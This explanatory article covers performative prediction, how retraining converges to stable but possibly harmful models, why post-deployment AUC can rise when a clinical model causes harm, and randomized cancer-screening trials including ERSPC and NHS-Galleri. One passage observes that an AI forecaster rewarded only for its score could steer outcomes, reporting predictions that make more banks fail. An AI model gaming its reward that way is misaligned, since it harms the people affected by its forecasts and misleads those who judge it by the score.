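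Stability is much easier to check than optimality. An evaluator collects data while the model is in use and checks whether any other model fits those data better. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that to confirm a model is optimal, the evaluator would have to know how every other model would perform after people had reacted to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data collected while a stable model is in use give its users no reason to change it, even if a better one exists.

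### A forecast that scores worse as it becomes more accurate

Suppose an agency publishes a probability p that a bank will fail within a year, and that the bank then fails with probability

R(p) = 0.05 + 0.9p.

If the agency reports 0, the chance of failure is 5%. If it reports 1, depositors panic and the chance is 95%. The agency has no other information about the bank, so its model is a single number, p.

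A report matches the resulting probability only if p = 0.05 + 0.9p, which gives p = 0.5. This is the only stable report. The expected Brier score is (1 − p)² if the bank fails and p² if it survives, weighted by the chance of each:

R(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − R(p))p² = R(p)(1 − 2p) + p²
= (0.05 + 0.9p)(1 − 2p) + p²
= 0.05 + 0.8p − 0.8p².

At p = 0.5 the score is 0.25, the highest value the formula can take, so the only perfectly calibrated report has the worst score. Reports of 0 and 1 both have the best possible score, 0.05, although neither is calibrated, because they lead to true probabilities of 5% and 95% respectively.

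This doesn't contradict the rule that the Brier score is strictly proper. That rule compares different reports about an event whose probability stays the same, and here the report changes the probability. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two effects by splitting the performative risk of a new model θ into its risk on data from the current model φ and the change that comes from replacing φ:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

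They call lowering the first term learning and lowering the second steering. Suppose the agency currently reports 0.5 and half of such banks fail. On those records, a report of 1 would score 0.5, twice as bad as the current 0.25, so an analyst who studied the records would reject it. But if the agency published a report of 1, almost every bank would then fail, and the score for that report would drop by 0.45, from 0.5 to 0.05.

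### Where retraining leads

When a model no longer fits the data, the usual remedy is to retrain it on newer data. In the example, the agency would publish a report, observe how often banks failed, and publish that frequency in its next report. The table shows what happens if the agency starts by publishing 10%, assuming it has enough banks to measure the frequency exactly.

| Times retrained | Report | Resulting chance of failure | Expected Brier score |
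|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 14.0% | 0.122 |
| 1 | 14.0% | 17.6% | 0.146 |
| 10 | 36.1% | 37.4% | 0.234 |
| 20 | 45.1% | 45.6% | 0.248 |
| 30 | 48.3% | 48.5% | 0.250 |

Each round removes a tenth of the remaining distance to 50%, and at every step the agency could truthfully say that its last report had been too low. Calibration improves each time, but the Brier score gets worse. The number of failures more than triples, even though nothing about the banks themselves has changed.

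Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions. First, the loss must be strongly convex in the model's parameters, which means it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount γ and so has one best fit. Second, the loss must be smooth, so that changing a data point by one unit changes the slope of the loss by at most β. Third, changing the parameters by one unit must shift the data distribution by at most ε, where ε < γ/β. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1. For the agency, γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.9, so the factor is 0.9, as in the table.

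If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. The hospital with the 30% threshold violates the third condition, because an arbitrarily small change in the prediction can halve a patient's risk. If its analysts retrain the model after every batch of patients, the prediction will alternate between 40% and 20%, and doctors will treat every second batch.

Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining on data from earlier versions of the model as well as the latest one reaches a stable model in a wider range of problems than using the latest data alone, and can get there faster. For example, suppose that forecasting an event with probability p makes it happen with probability 1 − p. A forecaster who starts at 20% and uses only the latest data will switch between 20% and 80% forever.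 Pooling the data from the first two rounds equally gives a forecast of 50%, which is stable because the event then happens 50% of the time.

Reaching a stable model faster is useful only if the model is good, which depends on how people respond to its predictions. Suppose a regulator reacts to the agency's warnings by rescuing banks, so that the chance of failure is 0.95 − 0.9p. The stable report is still 0.5 and still scores 0.25, but the score is now 0.95 − 2.8p + 2.8p², which is lowest at 0.5. The calibrated report is therefore the best one available when warnings prevent failures and the worst when they cause them. Data collected while the agency reports 0.5 look the same in both cases, because half the banks fail either way.

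### Accuracy is always possible

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, returned to Morgenstern's question and proved that social events can always be predicted accurately, even if people's response jumps as the prediction changes. The method needs roughly as much data and computing time as ordinary machine learning.

"Accurate" here means that the predictions agree with the outcomes that follow them, and the agreement has to hold within groups as well as overall. An evaluator chooses a collection of tests. Each test c(x, p) gives a weight to a case according to its features x and its prediction p. The predictions pass if, for every test,

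|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε,

where y is the outcome and ε is a small tolerance (not the ε in the convergence theorem). If the only test gives every case a weight of 1, the average prediction must match the average outcome. Another test might give weight only to men over 60 whose predicted risk is about 30%, so that errors in that group can't cancel out against errors elsewhere. Computer scientists call this property multicalibration.

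The proof uses algorithms designed for repeated rounds against a hostile opponent, who sees each prediction before choosing the outcome. Over many rounds, their average error on every test stays close to zero. Since this method works against an opponent who is trying to make the predictions wrong, it also works when depositors or doctors merely react to them. Perdomo runs the algorithm on n real cases and saves the prediction rule from each round. To predict a new case, he picks one of the saved rules at random. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many cases.

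In the hospital example, no single prediction comes true, but the model can get around this by choosing between two predictions at random. Suppose it predicts 30% for a randomly chosen half of the patients and 30.1% for the rest, and doctors treat only the second group. In the first group 40% have the event and in the second 20%, so the overall rate is 30%, almost exactly as predicted. The model would fail a test that treated 30% and 30.1% as entirely different predictions, but it would pass tests that change smoothly with the prediction, which are the kind Perdomo's guarantee covers.

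It would be a bad model to use. Among 1,000 patients there would be 300 events. If the model instead predicted 40% for everyone and doctors treated them all, there would be 200, and its Brier score would be slightly better, at 0.20 instead of 0.21, even though it overstated everyone's risk.

Perdomo gives a starker example, in which an event happens with probability p + 0.01 if the prediction p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. A model that mixes predictions of 0.5 and very slightly more passes every smooth test, but its Brier score is about 0.25, the worst that any model could get, and its predictions explain none of the variation in outcomes. Always predicting 0 or always predicting 1 would score 0.01. Perdomo also proved that multicalibrated predictions are performatively stable under the Brier score if the evaluator chooses suitable tests. Anyone who keeps correcting a model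 until it is calibrated should therefore expect a stable model, which may be far from optimal.

The word "always" applies to a setting where a prediction may affect the outcome but not the person's features, and where each person's outcome depends only on their own features and prediction. Those assumptions are reasonable for a patient with heart disease, but not for a navigation app, where a driver's journey time depends on what the app has told everybody else, or for a panic that spreads from one bank to another.

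### Learning from people who have already reacted

Perdomo's guarantee applies when people react to a model in the same way during training and afterwards. Developers often test a model on a small group first. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) asked how far the results from such a group apply to a larger population when either group or both may react to the predictions. One of their examples is a navigation company that tries a new model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area.

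They proved upper limits on how much worse a model can do in the population than in the sample. One part of each limit comes from ordinary sampling error and shrinks as the sample grows. Another part grows with m/n, the share of the n people in the sample whose data changed in response to predictions. If that share stays the same, a larger sample doesn't remove this part. A company that tests its app on ten times as many drivers will have less sampling error, but if one driver in five still changes route, it faces the same uncertainty from their reactions.

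In the worst case, the San Francisco drivers trust the app and behave as it predicted, so the model looks excellent, but drivers elsewhere then do the opposite of what it predicts. Rodemann and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

One example applies the theory to German employment records. Job centres use predictions of long-term unemployment to decide who gets a place in a training programme, and effective training makes the prediction less likely to come true. In a sample of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, the data of 1,816 (3%) had changed after 14 days. For a model retrained on the changed data, the theory guarantees with 95% confidence that log loss in the population is at most 0.3 higher than in the sample. Reactions account for 0.29 of that and sampling for 0.01. The guarantee is loose, since giving everyone a 50%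 chance would produce a log loss of 0.69.

For a second sample of 41,585 people, the researchers simulated giving training to the 1% at highest risk, then 2%, and so on up to 50%. They assumed that everyone who received training found work. The limit on the model's extra error rose as the share of people trained increased.

The results show a rise in the upper limit on error, but the actual error could have stayed well below that limit. The study also simulated the training and assumed it always worked. The results therefore don't show that real job centres lose accuracy when they help more people. Rodemann and colleagues call the exercise an illustration because a real application would need records of past predictions, which are usually unavailable. Without those records, nobody can tell how many of the 1,816 people changed because of a prediction and how many would have changed anyway.

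The theory suggests keeping the original model, fitted before anyone had seen a prediction, because it has the tightest guarantee. Retraining on people who have already reacted weakens the guarantee for everyone else, though the later data are still useful for estimating how many people are likely to react. This advice is nearly the opposite of the usual practice of replacing a model whenever newer data arrive, but the original model will also become outdated if the world changes for other reasons.

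### A good score in a worse world

Suppose the agency rates 100 banks. If it reports 0 for all of them, about 5 fail, and if it reports 1, about 95 fail. The Brier score is 0.05 either way, so the two policies have the same performative risk. An AI forecaster rewarded only for its score would have no reason to prefer reporting 0.

As Perdomo notes, the framework also allows a loss that counts the outcome itself instead of the error in the prediction. If each failure counts as a loss of 1, reporting 0 has a risk of 0.05 and reporting 1 has a risk of 0.95. The agency's best policy is then to declare every bank safe, but depositors who worked this out would stop believing the agency.

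Fybish and Susnjak describe a debate about whether to use such effects or cancel them out. The appraisal view, as the philosopher Donal Khosrowi calls it, is that a prediction's influence can be a good thing. The mitigation view is that modellers should anticipate people's responses and adjust for them. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because the appraisal view may let modellers' values shape a prediction until it is no longer credible, and mitigation may lose real benefits, such as the rescue of a bank after a warning.

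The 2020 framework also can't represent the absence of a model. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that it therefore can't define the effect of deploying one. For the agency, reporting 0 is different from saying nothing, because an official all-clear may calm depositors who were already nervous. If 10 of the 100 banks would have failed without any forecasts, the all-clear prevents 5 failures and a calibrated report of 0.5 causes 40. If only 2 would have failed, even the all-clear causes 3. The agency could estimate how many would fail without forecasts by withholding its forecasts for a random selection of banks and counting the failures among them.

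## Why accuracy after deployment can mislead

Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that when doctors use a prediction model to choose treatments, its accuracy can improve because patients are doing worse, and decline because they are doing better. A hospital that compares a model's predictions with what happens to patients can therefore be misled about whether the model is helping. The comparison is still useful for detecting that a model has gone out of date, for example because a new scanner produces different images. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues that developers pay too little attention to such monitoring, and that by the time doctors notice a model getting worse, patients may already have been harmed.

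### A harmful model whose AUC rises

In one example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to keep it for the patients likely to live longest. Researchers use past records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow ones, so the centre has stopped treating the patients who benefited.

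To see the effect on the AUC, suppose the centre has 1,000 patients with slow tumours and 1,000 with fast tumours. Of the patients with slow tumours, 60% survive with or without radiotherapy. Radiotherapy raises survival among those with fast tumours from 30% to 50%.

Since the model makes only two predictions, its AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had slow tumours and the share of non-survivors who had fast ones. While the centre treats everyone, 600 of the 1,100 survivors had slow tumours (55%) and 500 of the 900 non-survivors had fast ones (56%), so the AUC is 0.55. Under the new policy, the shares are 600 of 900 (67%) and 700 of 1,100 (64%), so the AUC rises to 0.65, even though survival falls from 55% to 45% and 200 more patients die.

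Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. This differs from Merton's use of the term, because the model's prediction did not come true. It gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 50% chance of survival, but only 30% survived. The AUC did not fall because it measures only how well the model ranks patients, and the ranking was still accurate.

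Doctors sometimes treat patients less because their prognosis is poor. The paper's real-world example is the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor prognosis from futile treatment. Withdrawing life support after a poor coma prognosis raises the same concern.

### A helpful model whose AUC falls

The opposite happened in the hospital example, which had 1,000 patients at 40% risk and another 1,000 at 10%. Treating the high-risk group prevented 200 events but lowered the AUC from 0.70 to 0.60.

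A more effective treatment would lower the model's measured accuracy further. If treatment cut the risk in the high-risk group from 40% to 5%, only 150 patients would have an event, but the AUC would be 0.41, which is worse than ranking patients at random. A hospital that withdrew the model because of this score and went back to treating nobody would have 350 more events.

### Telling harm from benefit

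Both examples meet the assumptions of the theorems. The model uses a single feature with two values, such as fast or slow growth. Before deployment, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat exactly those patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold that lies between the model's two predictions. The share of patients with each feature value stays the same.

Under these assumptions, treatment changes for only one of the two groups. Let q be the share of patients in the group with the higher predicted probability, μ₁ the outcome rate in that group, μ₀ the rate in the other group and p the overall rate. Then

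AUC = ½ + q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀) / [2p(1 − p)].

When only one group's survival rate changes, the AUC rises if the gap between the groups widens and falls if it narrows. To tell whether a wider gap is good or bad, an evaluator needs to know the earlier policy, because it determines which group's treatment changed. The medical centre used to treat everyone, so only the patients with fast tumours lost their treatment. They already had the lower survival rate, so a wider gap means that more of them died.

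The same reasoning covers every case:

| Who gets treatment under the model | Earlier policy | Whose treatment changes | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat everyone | Poor prognosis: they lose it | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat no one | Good prognosis: they gain it | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat everyone | Low risk: they lose it | Benefit | Harm |
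| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat no one | High risk: they gain it | Harm | Benefit |

The table doesn't include the model's AUC on the old records. A model that ranked patients very well before deployment can do as much harm as one that ranked them badly.

If the treatment helps both groups, we can predict whether the AUC will rise or fall. It rises when doctors reserve the treatment for patients with a good prognosis and falls when they give it to those at high risk. The AUC then adds no information, because we already know that taking an effective treatment away does harm and providing it does good. The table is more useful when nobody knows whether the treatment works in the group whose care changed. Even then, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend it only for working out afterwards whether a model did harm, not for evaluating new ones.

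They also ran numerical experiments with about 4,600 combinations of settings, varying the size of the groups, the effect of the treatment and how much that effect differed between groups. Some harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUC, even without extreme treatment effects or large differences in effect between the groups. In the radiotherapy example, treatment multiplies the odds of survival with a fast tumour by 2.3, which is within the range they tried. The table was correct in every case, but the simulated patients met all of its assumptions, so the experiments check the algebra and don't show how often hospitals use harmful models of this kind.

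### A model that stays calibrated

Checking calibration would have revealed a problem at the medical centre, because the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast tumours and only 30% survived. The paper's second main result is that a model calibrated on the old records will pass this check after deployment only if, in each group, the treatment policy stayed the same or the treatment makes no difference to the outcome rate.

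The proof is short. For a group with feature x, let π₀(x) be 1 if doctors treated the group before deployment and 0 if they did not, and let π₁(x) be the same for the period afterwards. The change in the group's outcome rate is

[π₁(x) − π₀(x)] × [P(Y₁ = 1 | x) − P(Y₀ = 1 | x)].

A model calibrated on the old records predicts each group's old rate exactly. To be calibrated after deployment, it must also match each group's new rate, so the rates can't change. That requires one of the two bracketed factors to be zero for each group.

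Such a model can still be useful for treatment decisions, contrary to what van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude, because the theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts. If the centre had instead stopped treating patients with slow tumours, survival would have stayed at 60% and 50%, and the model would have remained perfectly calibrated. Half the patients would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did not help them.

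The result also assumes exact calibration, which no hospital can confirm. Among 1,000 patients with a true risk of 40%, chance could easily produce between 370 and 430 events, so if using the model prevented 25 events, it could still appear calibrated.

When calibration does change, the direction of the change indicates whether outcomes got better or worse. If a model was calibrated at first, comparing its predictions with new outcomes amounts to comparing patients before and after deployment. A drop in survival from 50% to 30% is a reason for alarm, while a drop in serious events from 40% to 20% is good news. But other policies may have changed in the same period, or outcomes may have been improving anyway, so this comparison can't show that the model was responsible.

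### When the assumptions fail

The table can mislead if doctors used to treat some patients and not others. Suppose they treated a random half of each group, and now treat only the high-risk group. One group gains treatment and the other loses it, so the AUC can fall whether patients do better or worse:

- If treatment cuts the risk from 40% to 20% in the high-risk group and from 10% to 5% in the low-risk group, the new policy lowers the overall event rate from 19% to 15%. The AUC falls from 0.68 to 0.60.
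- If treatment cuts the risk from 40% to 38% in the high-risk group and from 20% to 10% in the low-risk group, the event rate rises from 27% to 29%. The AUC falls from 0.65 to 0.61.

The table can also be wrong when there are three risk groups. Suppose equal numbers of patients have risks of 10%, 30% and 40%, and doctors who used to treat nobody start treating the two higher-risk groups. Treatment cuts the 30% risk to 10% and the 40% risk to 35%. Events fall from 27% to 18% of patients, but the AUC rises from 0.67 to 0.69, which the table would class as harm. The calibration theorem also requires a feature with only two values. With more values, two kinds of patient can share the same prediction. If treatment helps one kind as much as it harms the other, the model stays calibrated even though outcomes have changed for both.

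The AUC can also change when treatment stays the same. Suppose the hospital treats nobody, and the share of its patients who are high-risk falls from 50% to 10%. The AUC then falls from 0.70 to 0.62, which would count as a benefit under the table. The model is still perfectly calibrated, because patients in each group have the same risk as before.

Van Amsterdam (2024) argues in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* that, in prognosis, a different mix of patients typically changes the AUC but not the risk for a given set of features, because features such as age and cholesterol help cause a later heart attack. In diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms, so when a disease becomes more common, the AUC should stay the same while calibration changes.

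He tested the part about AUC on 1,170 validation studies of 342 cardiovascular models. The variance of the relative change in AUC between the original study and later ones was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. But only 16 of the studies were of diagnostic models. The data also included no calibration figures, so the other half of the theory remains untested. If the theory is right, a prognostic model whose AUC falls while its calibration stays the same is probably being used on a different mix of patients. A change in calibration is more likely to mean that treatment has changed, though it could also come from a shift in a feature the model leaves out.

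### Monitoring and retraining

The US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency both recommend monitoring AI models after deployment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues object that the guidance is mostly about predictive performance, and that monitoring this would not protect patients from a model like the radiotherapy model.

Automatic retraining could make the harm permanent. If the medical centre retrained its model on the new records, the model would predict 60% survival for slow tumours and 30% for fast ones. Both figures would be correct, and the AUC would stay at 0.65. The model would be performatively stable, and the centre would keep refusing radiotherapy to the patients it helps. The new records would contain no treated patients with fast tumours, so nobody could learn from those records that radiotherapy helps them.

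Retraining can also undo a benefit. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* simulates an alarm that prompts people to prevent a bad outcome in anyone whose predicted risk is above 50%. The share of people with the outcome fell from about half to about 3% after deployment. It rose again after retraining, because the new model was trained on data from people protected by the old model's alarms and so underestimated their risk. The paper proves that the effect of such an update can't be estimated from the current model's records without an experiment or further assumptions.

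The same error can hide a drug's danger. In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) imagine a score showing that a drug raises the risk of emergency admission. Doctors take patients off the drug, and fewer of those patients need emergency care. If analysts then fit a new score using the prescriptions recorded before the doctors stepped in, the drug will look safer than it is. They also prove that a statistical method that improves predictions when nobody acts on them can make predictions worse when people do.

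One remedy is a hold-out set, a group of patients whose doctors don't receive the score, so that analysts can retrain the model on people it has not affected. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) explains that a hospital has to create this group deliberately. Analysts can't use patients who received a score but no treatment instead, since many of them will have gone untreated because their scores were low. But in the hospital example, a random 10% hold-out set would include 100 patients at high risk, 20 of whom would have an event that treatment would have prevented.

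Monitoring can also account for the treatment each patient received. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) studies a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors can respond to a warning by booking a follow-up appointment. If the appointments work, fewer of the flagged patients return, and the model seems to raise too many false alarms.

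Feng and colleagues simulated twelve situations in which the true risk of readmission suddenly rose. A monitor that ignored the effect of follow-up was the fastest to raise an alarm when the rise affected all patients, partly because the model's apparent accuracy had already dropped at deployment. In other situations it was among the slowest. The method that most reliably detected the rise compared each outcome with the model's prediction for the treatment the patient actually received. This requires a model that gives a separate risk for each treatment, and records of everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome. The method checks only the predictions, and Feng and colleagues note that finding out whether the model helps patients would take a different kind of randomization.

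A more basic question is whether the predictions affect outcomes at all. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes testing this by assigning predictions at random before deployment and comparing the outcomes. By the paper's formula, detecting a difference between event rates of 40% and 20% takes about 40 people per group, but detecting one between 40% and 38% takes about 4,600. Even with groups of these sizes, the test would miss the difference about half the time. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that such experiments may be unethical in medicine, where a random prediction could lead a doctor to give the wrong treatment.

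A hospital can measure a treatment's effect without random predictions if it treats everyone above a fixed risk threshold and nobody below it. Patients just above and just below the threshold are much alike, so a difference in their outcomes is good evidence of what the treatment does. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, normally requires the model and threshold to stay the same. In *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*, Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025) extended it to models that change. They did this by working out what score each patient would have received under other versions of the model.

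A simulation tested the method on a programme that referred patients at high risk of heart disease to preventive care, with the referral threshold adjusted every 100 patients. The method estimated that referral raised attendance by 24.0 percentage points, and the true figure was 24.7. Unlike the AUC, this estimate would not change direction depending on which patients doctors previously treated. But it applies only to patients near the threshold, and a treatment that helps them may do little for those at much higher or lower risk.

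## Randomized trials of cancer screening

Unlike a comparison around a threshold, a randomized trial can measure a programme's average effect on everyone who takes part. Cancer researchers have run randomized trials of screening for decades. These trials can show whether early detection prevents deaths, but they can take twenty years to do so, and researchers now disagree about whether an earlier measurement can replace counting deaths.

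### How a screening trial removes the biases

Investigators start with people who have not been diagnosed with the cancer. They offer screening to a randomly chosen half, while the other half receive usual care. They follow everyone from the day of randomization and count deaths from the cancer in each group, including deaths among people who declined screening or whose cancers the test missed.

Measuring survival from randomization removes lead time. The man in the earlier example died of lung cancer at 70 whether or not screening found it early. If he had entered a trial at 60, he would have died ten years after randomization in either group.

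Counting deaths among everyone in each group removes length bias. In the earlier example, 10% of patients with slow tumours and 70% of those with fast ones died, whatever doctors did. If each group in a trial develops 100 tumours of each kind, each will have 10 + 70 = 80 deaths. A screen might find 80 of the slow tumours and 20 of the fast ones. Only 22 of the 100 patients with these tumours die, so the screen looks effective. But the other 100 patients with tumours in the screened group have 20 slow ones and 80 fast ones, and 58 of them die. The screened group's total is therefore 80 deaths, the same as the control group's.

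Harmless cancers don't distort the count either, because they add diagnoses but no deaths, unless the treatment itself kills someone.

Investigators randomize the offer of screening because they can't force anyone to attend. People who accept often differ from people who refuse. For example, a trial might have two groups of 10,000, with only one invited to screening. In each group, 7,000 people would accept an invitation and have a 1% risk of dying of the cancer if unscreened, while 3,000 would refuse and have a 2% risk. If screening has no effect, each group would have 130 deaths. An analyst who compared only the attenders with the whole control group would find death rates of 1% and 1.3% and wrongly attribute the difference to screening.

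Counting everyone dilutes the measured effect. If screening prevents 20% of deaths among attenders, the invited group has 116 deaths (56 among attenders and 60 among refusers) against 130 in the control group, a reduction of 11%. Investigators can recover the 20% figure if an invitation makes no difference to people who ignore it. In that case, about 60 of the control group's deaths were among people who would have refused screening, and the remaining 70 can be compared with the attenders' 56.

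Someone still has to decide which deaths the cancer caused. Marcus discusses two ways to get this wrong. In "sticking diagnosis", a death from something else is attributed to a known cancer. This makes screening look worse, because more people in the screened group have a diagnosis. In "slippery linkage", a death that results from screening, such as one from complications of a biopsy, is attributed to another cause, which makes screening look better. Using reviewers who don't know which group a person was in can reduce both errors.

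### Estimating overdiagnosis from extra diagnoses

A trial can also estimate overdiagnosis. Randomization gives both groups about the same number of cancers, so if screening only made diagnoses earlier, the control group would eventually have as many diagnoses as the screened group. Any excess that remains in the screened group is overdiagnosis.

For example, suppose 100 cancers a year would cause symptoms in each group. A perfect test finds each one three years before it would cause symptoms, along with 10 harmless cancers a year, and the investigators screen one group for five years. By the end of the fifth year they have found every cancer that would have caused symptoms by the end of the eighth, plus 50 harmless ones. The table gives the cumulative number of diagnoses, first with an unscreened control group and then with a control group in which half the people get the same screening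 elsewhere.

| End of year | Screened group | Unscreened controls | Excess | Half-screened controls | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 850 | 500 | 350 | 675 | 175 |
| 8 | 850 | 800 | 50 | 825 | 25 |
| 12 | 1,250 | 1,200 | 50 | 1,225 | 25 |

An analyst who stopped at year five would overstate overdiagnosis by a factor of seven, because 300 of the 350 extra diagnoses are cancers that would have been diagnosed later without screening. From year eight, the excess equals the number of overdiagnosed cancers if none of the controls were screened. If half of them were, the excess is half the true number, and longer follow-up will not correct it.

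If the investigators never stopped screening, the excess would always include about 300 cancers that had not yet caused symptoms. If they offered screening to the control group at the end of the trial, as investigators sometimes feel obliged to do, some of that group would be overdiagnosed too and the excess would shrink. Real lead times also vary, and a few very slow cancers can keep the excess falling for decades.

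### The European prostate trial

The European Randomized Study of Screening for Prostate Cancer began in 1993. It offered men repeated blood tests for PSA (prostate-specific antigen), a protein whose level often rises with prostate cancer. In *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening* (2025), Roobol, de Vos and colleagues give the results for 162,236 men in eight countries, aged 55 to 69 when they joined. The median follow-up was 23 years.

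The death rate from prostate cancer was 13% lower in the group offered screening (rate ratio 0.87, 95% confidence interval 0.80 to 0.95). The absolute reduction was only 0.22 percentage points, because fewer than 2% of the men died of prostate cancer even without screening. The screening group also had 30% more diagnoses.

The 30% is relative to the control group, so 30 of every 130 diagnoses in the screening group, or 23%, were extra. Most of these were probably overdiagnoses, since few prostate cancers would take more than two decades to cause symptoms. The true share could be higher, because men in the control group could also get PSA tests from their own doctors. Those tests would have reduced both the excess of diagnoses and the apparent benefit of screening.

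Roobol and colleagues compare the results with those at 16 years. The first two rows below give their figures, with 95% intervals, and the last two are calculated from those figures by division and multiplication.

| | After 16 years | After 23 years |
|---|---|---|
| Men invited per death averted | 628 (419–1,481) | 456 (306–943) |
| Extra diagnoses per death averted | 18 (12–45) | 12 (8–26) |
| Deaths averted per 1,000 men invited | 1.6 | 2.2 |
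| Extra diagnoses per 1,000 men invited | 29 | 26 |

The balance improved because more deaths were averted and the control group caught up on some of the diagnoses. The harm came first, because a man can have a biopsy and an operation within months of a PSA test, while the death that screening prevents might have been fifteen years away. At 16 years, the programme appeared to cause 50% more extra diagnoses per death averted than it did at 23 years. The intervals are wide, though, and even at 23 years the number of men invited per death averted could plausibly be as low as 306 or as high as 943.

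The relative benefit of screening shrank while the number of lives saved rose. In 2009 the trial showed that screening cut deaths by about a fifth, according to Amazing Erasmus MC's *Long-term results*, from the Rotterdam hospital that led the study. The later figure was 13%, probably in part because it includes deaths from cancers that developed after the men had become too old for the programme. A reader who saw only one of the two measures could draw the wrong conclusion about the value of waiting for later results.

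### NHS-Galleri

Galleri is a blood test from the American company GRAIL that looks for many cancers at once. Tumours shed DNA into the blood, and GRAIL uses an AI system to classify chemical marks on that DNA (McGill Office for Science and Society, *This Blood Test Screens for Cancer. Should You Vote for It?*). The system reports whether there is a sign of cancer and, if so, which organ it probably comes from. NHS-Galleri, a trial in England's National Health Service, is the first randomized trial of such a test to report results.

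About 142,000 volunteers aged 50 to 77 gave blood at up to three yearly visits. The investigators tested the samples from a randomly chosen half of the volunteers and stored the rest. Everyone kept their usual care, including NHS screening for breast, bowel and cervical cancer. Attendance was over 91% at the second visit and over 88% at the third (Levin-Scherz, 2026, *Grail multicancer early detection test did not significantly reduce Stage III*).

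Counting deaths would have taken too long, so the investigators chose a surrogate, the number of people diagnosed at stage III or IV with any of 12 cancers. At stage III a cancer has typically grown into nearby tissue or lymph nodes, and at stage IV it has spread to distant organs. The trial was designed to find a 20% reduction in these late-stage diagnoses. *Effect of Screening with Multicancer Early-Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* (Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports 3% more such diagnoses in the tested group, with a 95% interval from 8% fewer to 14% more. The trial missed its primary endpoint, and the interval excludes a 20% reduction.

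The test performed much as expected. *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Neal, Dolly and colleagues, 2026) reports a specificity of at least 99.5%, meaning that at most one in 200 people without cancer had a false alarm. About half of those with a positive result turned out to have cancer. Depending on the round, the test flagged 27–37% of all cancers diagnosed in the following year, and 48–63% of the 12 chosen types. The investigators could not have determined from these figures whether the number of late-stage diagnoses would fall.

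The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* gives counts for all cancer types. Doctors diagnosed 3,637 cancers in the tested group and 3,400 in the control group. Screening of any kind found 1,173 of the cancers in the tested group and 290 of those in the control group. The four-to-one ratio that GRAIL and the trial team both emphasize therefore compares cancers found by screening. Total diagnoses were only 7% higher in the tested group.

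Comparing the two groups gives a better idea of what the test did. Screening found 883 more cancers in the tested group than in the comparison group, and doctors found 646 fewer by other routes (2,464 against 3,110). Since the groups were about equal in size, about 646 of the extra screening diagnoses replaced ones that symptoms or other tests would have led to during the trial. The remaining 237 were additional. They correspond to the excess of 350 in the example above, but follow-up ended a median of 17 months after the third test, too early to separate overdiagnoses from cancers that would have been found later.

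### The dispute over stage IV

The tested group had 14% fewer stage IV diagnoses of the 12 chosen cancers, with a 95% interval from 26% fewer to no difference. NHS-Galleri reports that the reduction grew from 9% in the first round to 22% in the second and 26% in the third.

Charles Swanton, who co-leads the trial, argues that this matters to patients because for many cancers the outlook is far worse at stage IV than at any earlier stage. He adds that the investigators planned the stage IV comparison in advance. The missed endpoint is compatible with his view. Suppose the control group had 100 diagnoses at stage III and 100 at stage IV. With 14% fewer at stage IV and 3% more overall, the tested group would have 86 at stage IV and 120 at stage III. Fourteen of the 20 extra stage III cancers could be ones that would otherwise have been found at stage IV, which would leave the combined total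 unchanged. The other six could be cancers that would otherwise have been found after the trial's follow-up ended.

Richard Houlston of the Institute of Cancer Research in London considers that explanation speculative. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to press release from Grail on full results*, he objects that the company led with a secondary result after the trial missed its main outcome. He adds that chance could still explain some of the findings. Investigators who examine enough secondary outcomes will usually find one that looks favourable. Levin-Scherz describes the 14% reduction as not statistically significant.

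Nitzan Rosenfeld, director of the Barts Cancer Institute, takes a position between the two. In the same collection, he warns against changing the criteria for success after the fact, but he finds the trend across screening rounds the most exciting part of the results because it suggests that the benefit might keep growing if screening continued. He adds that the trial did not test this.

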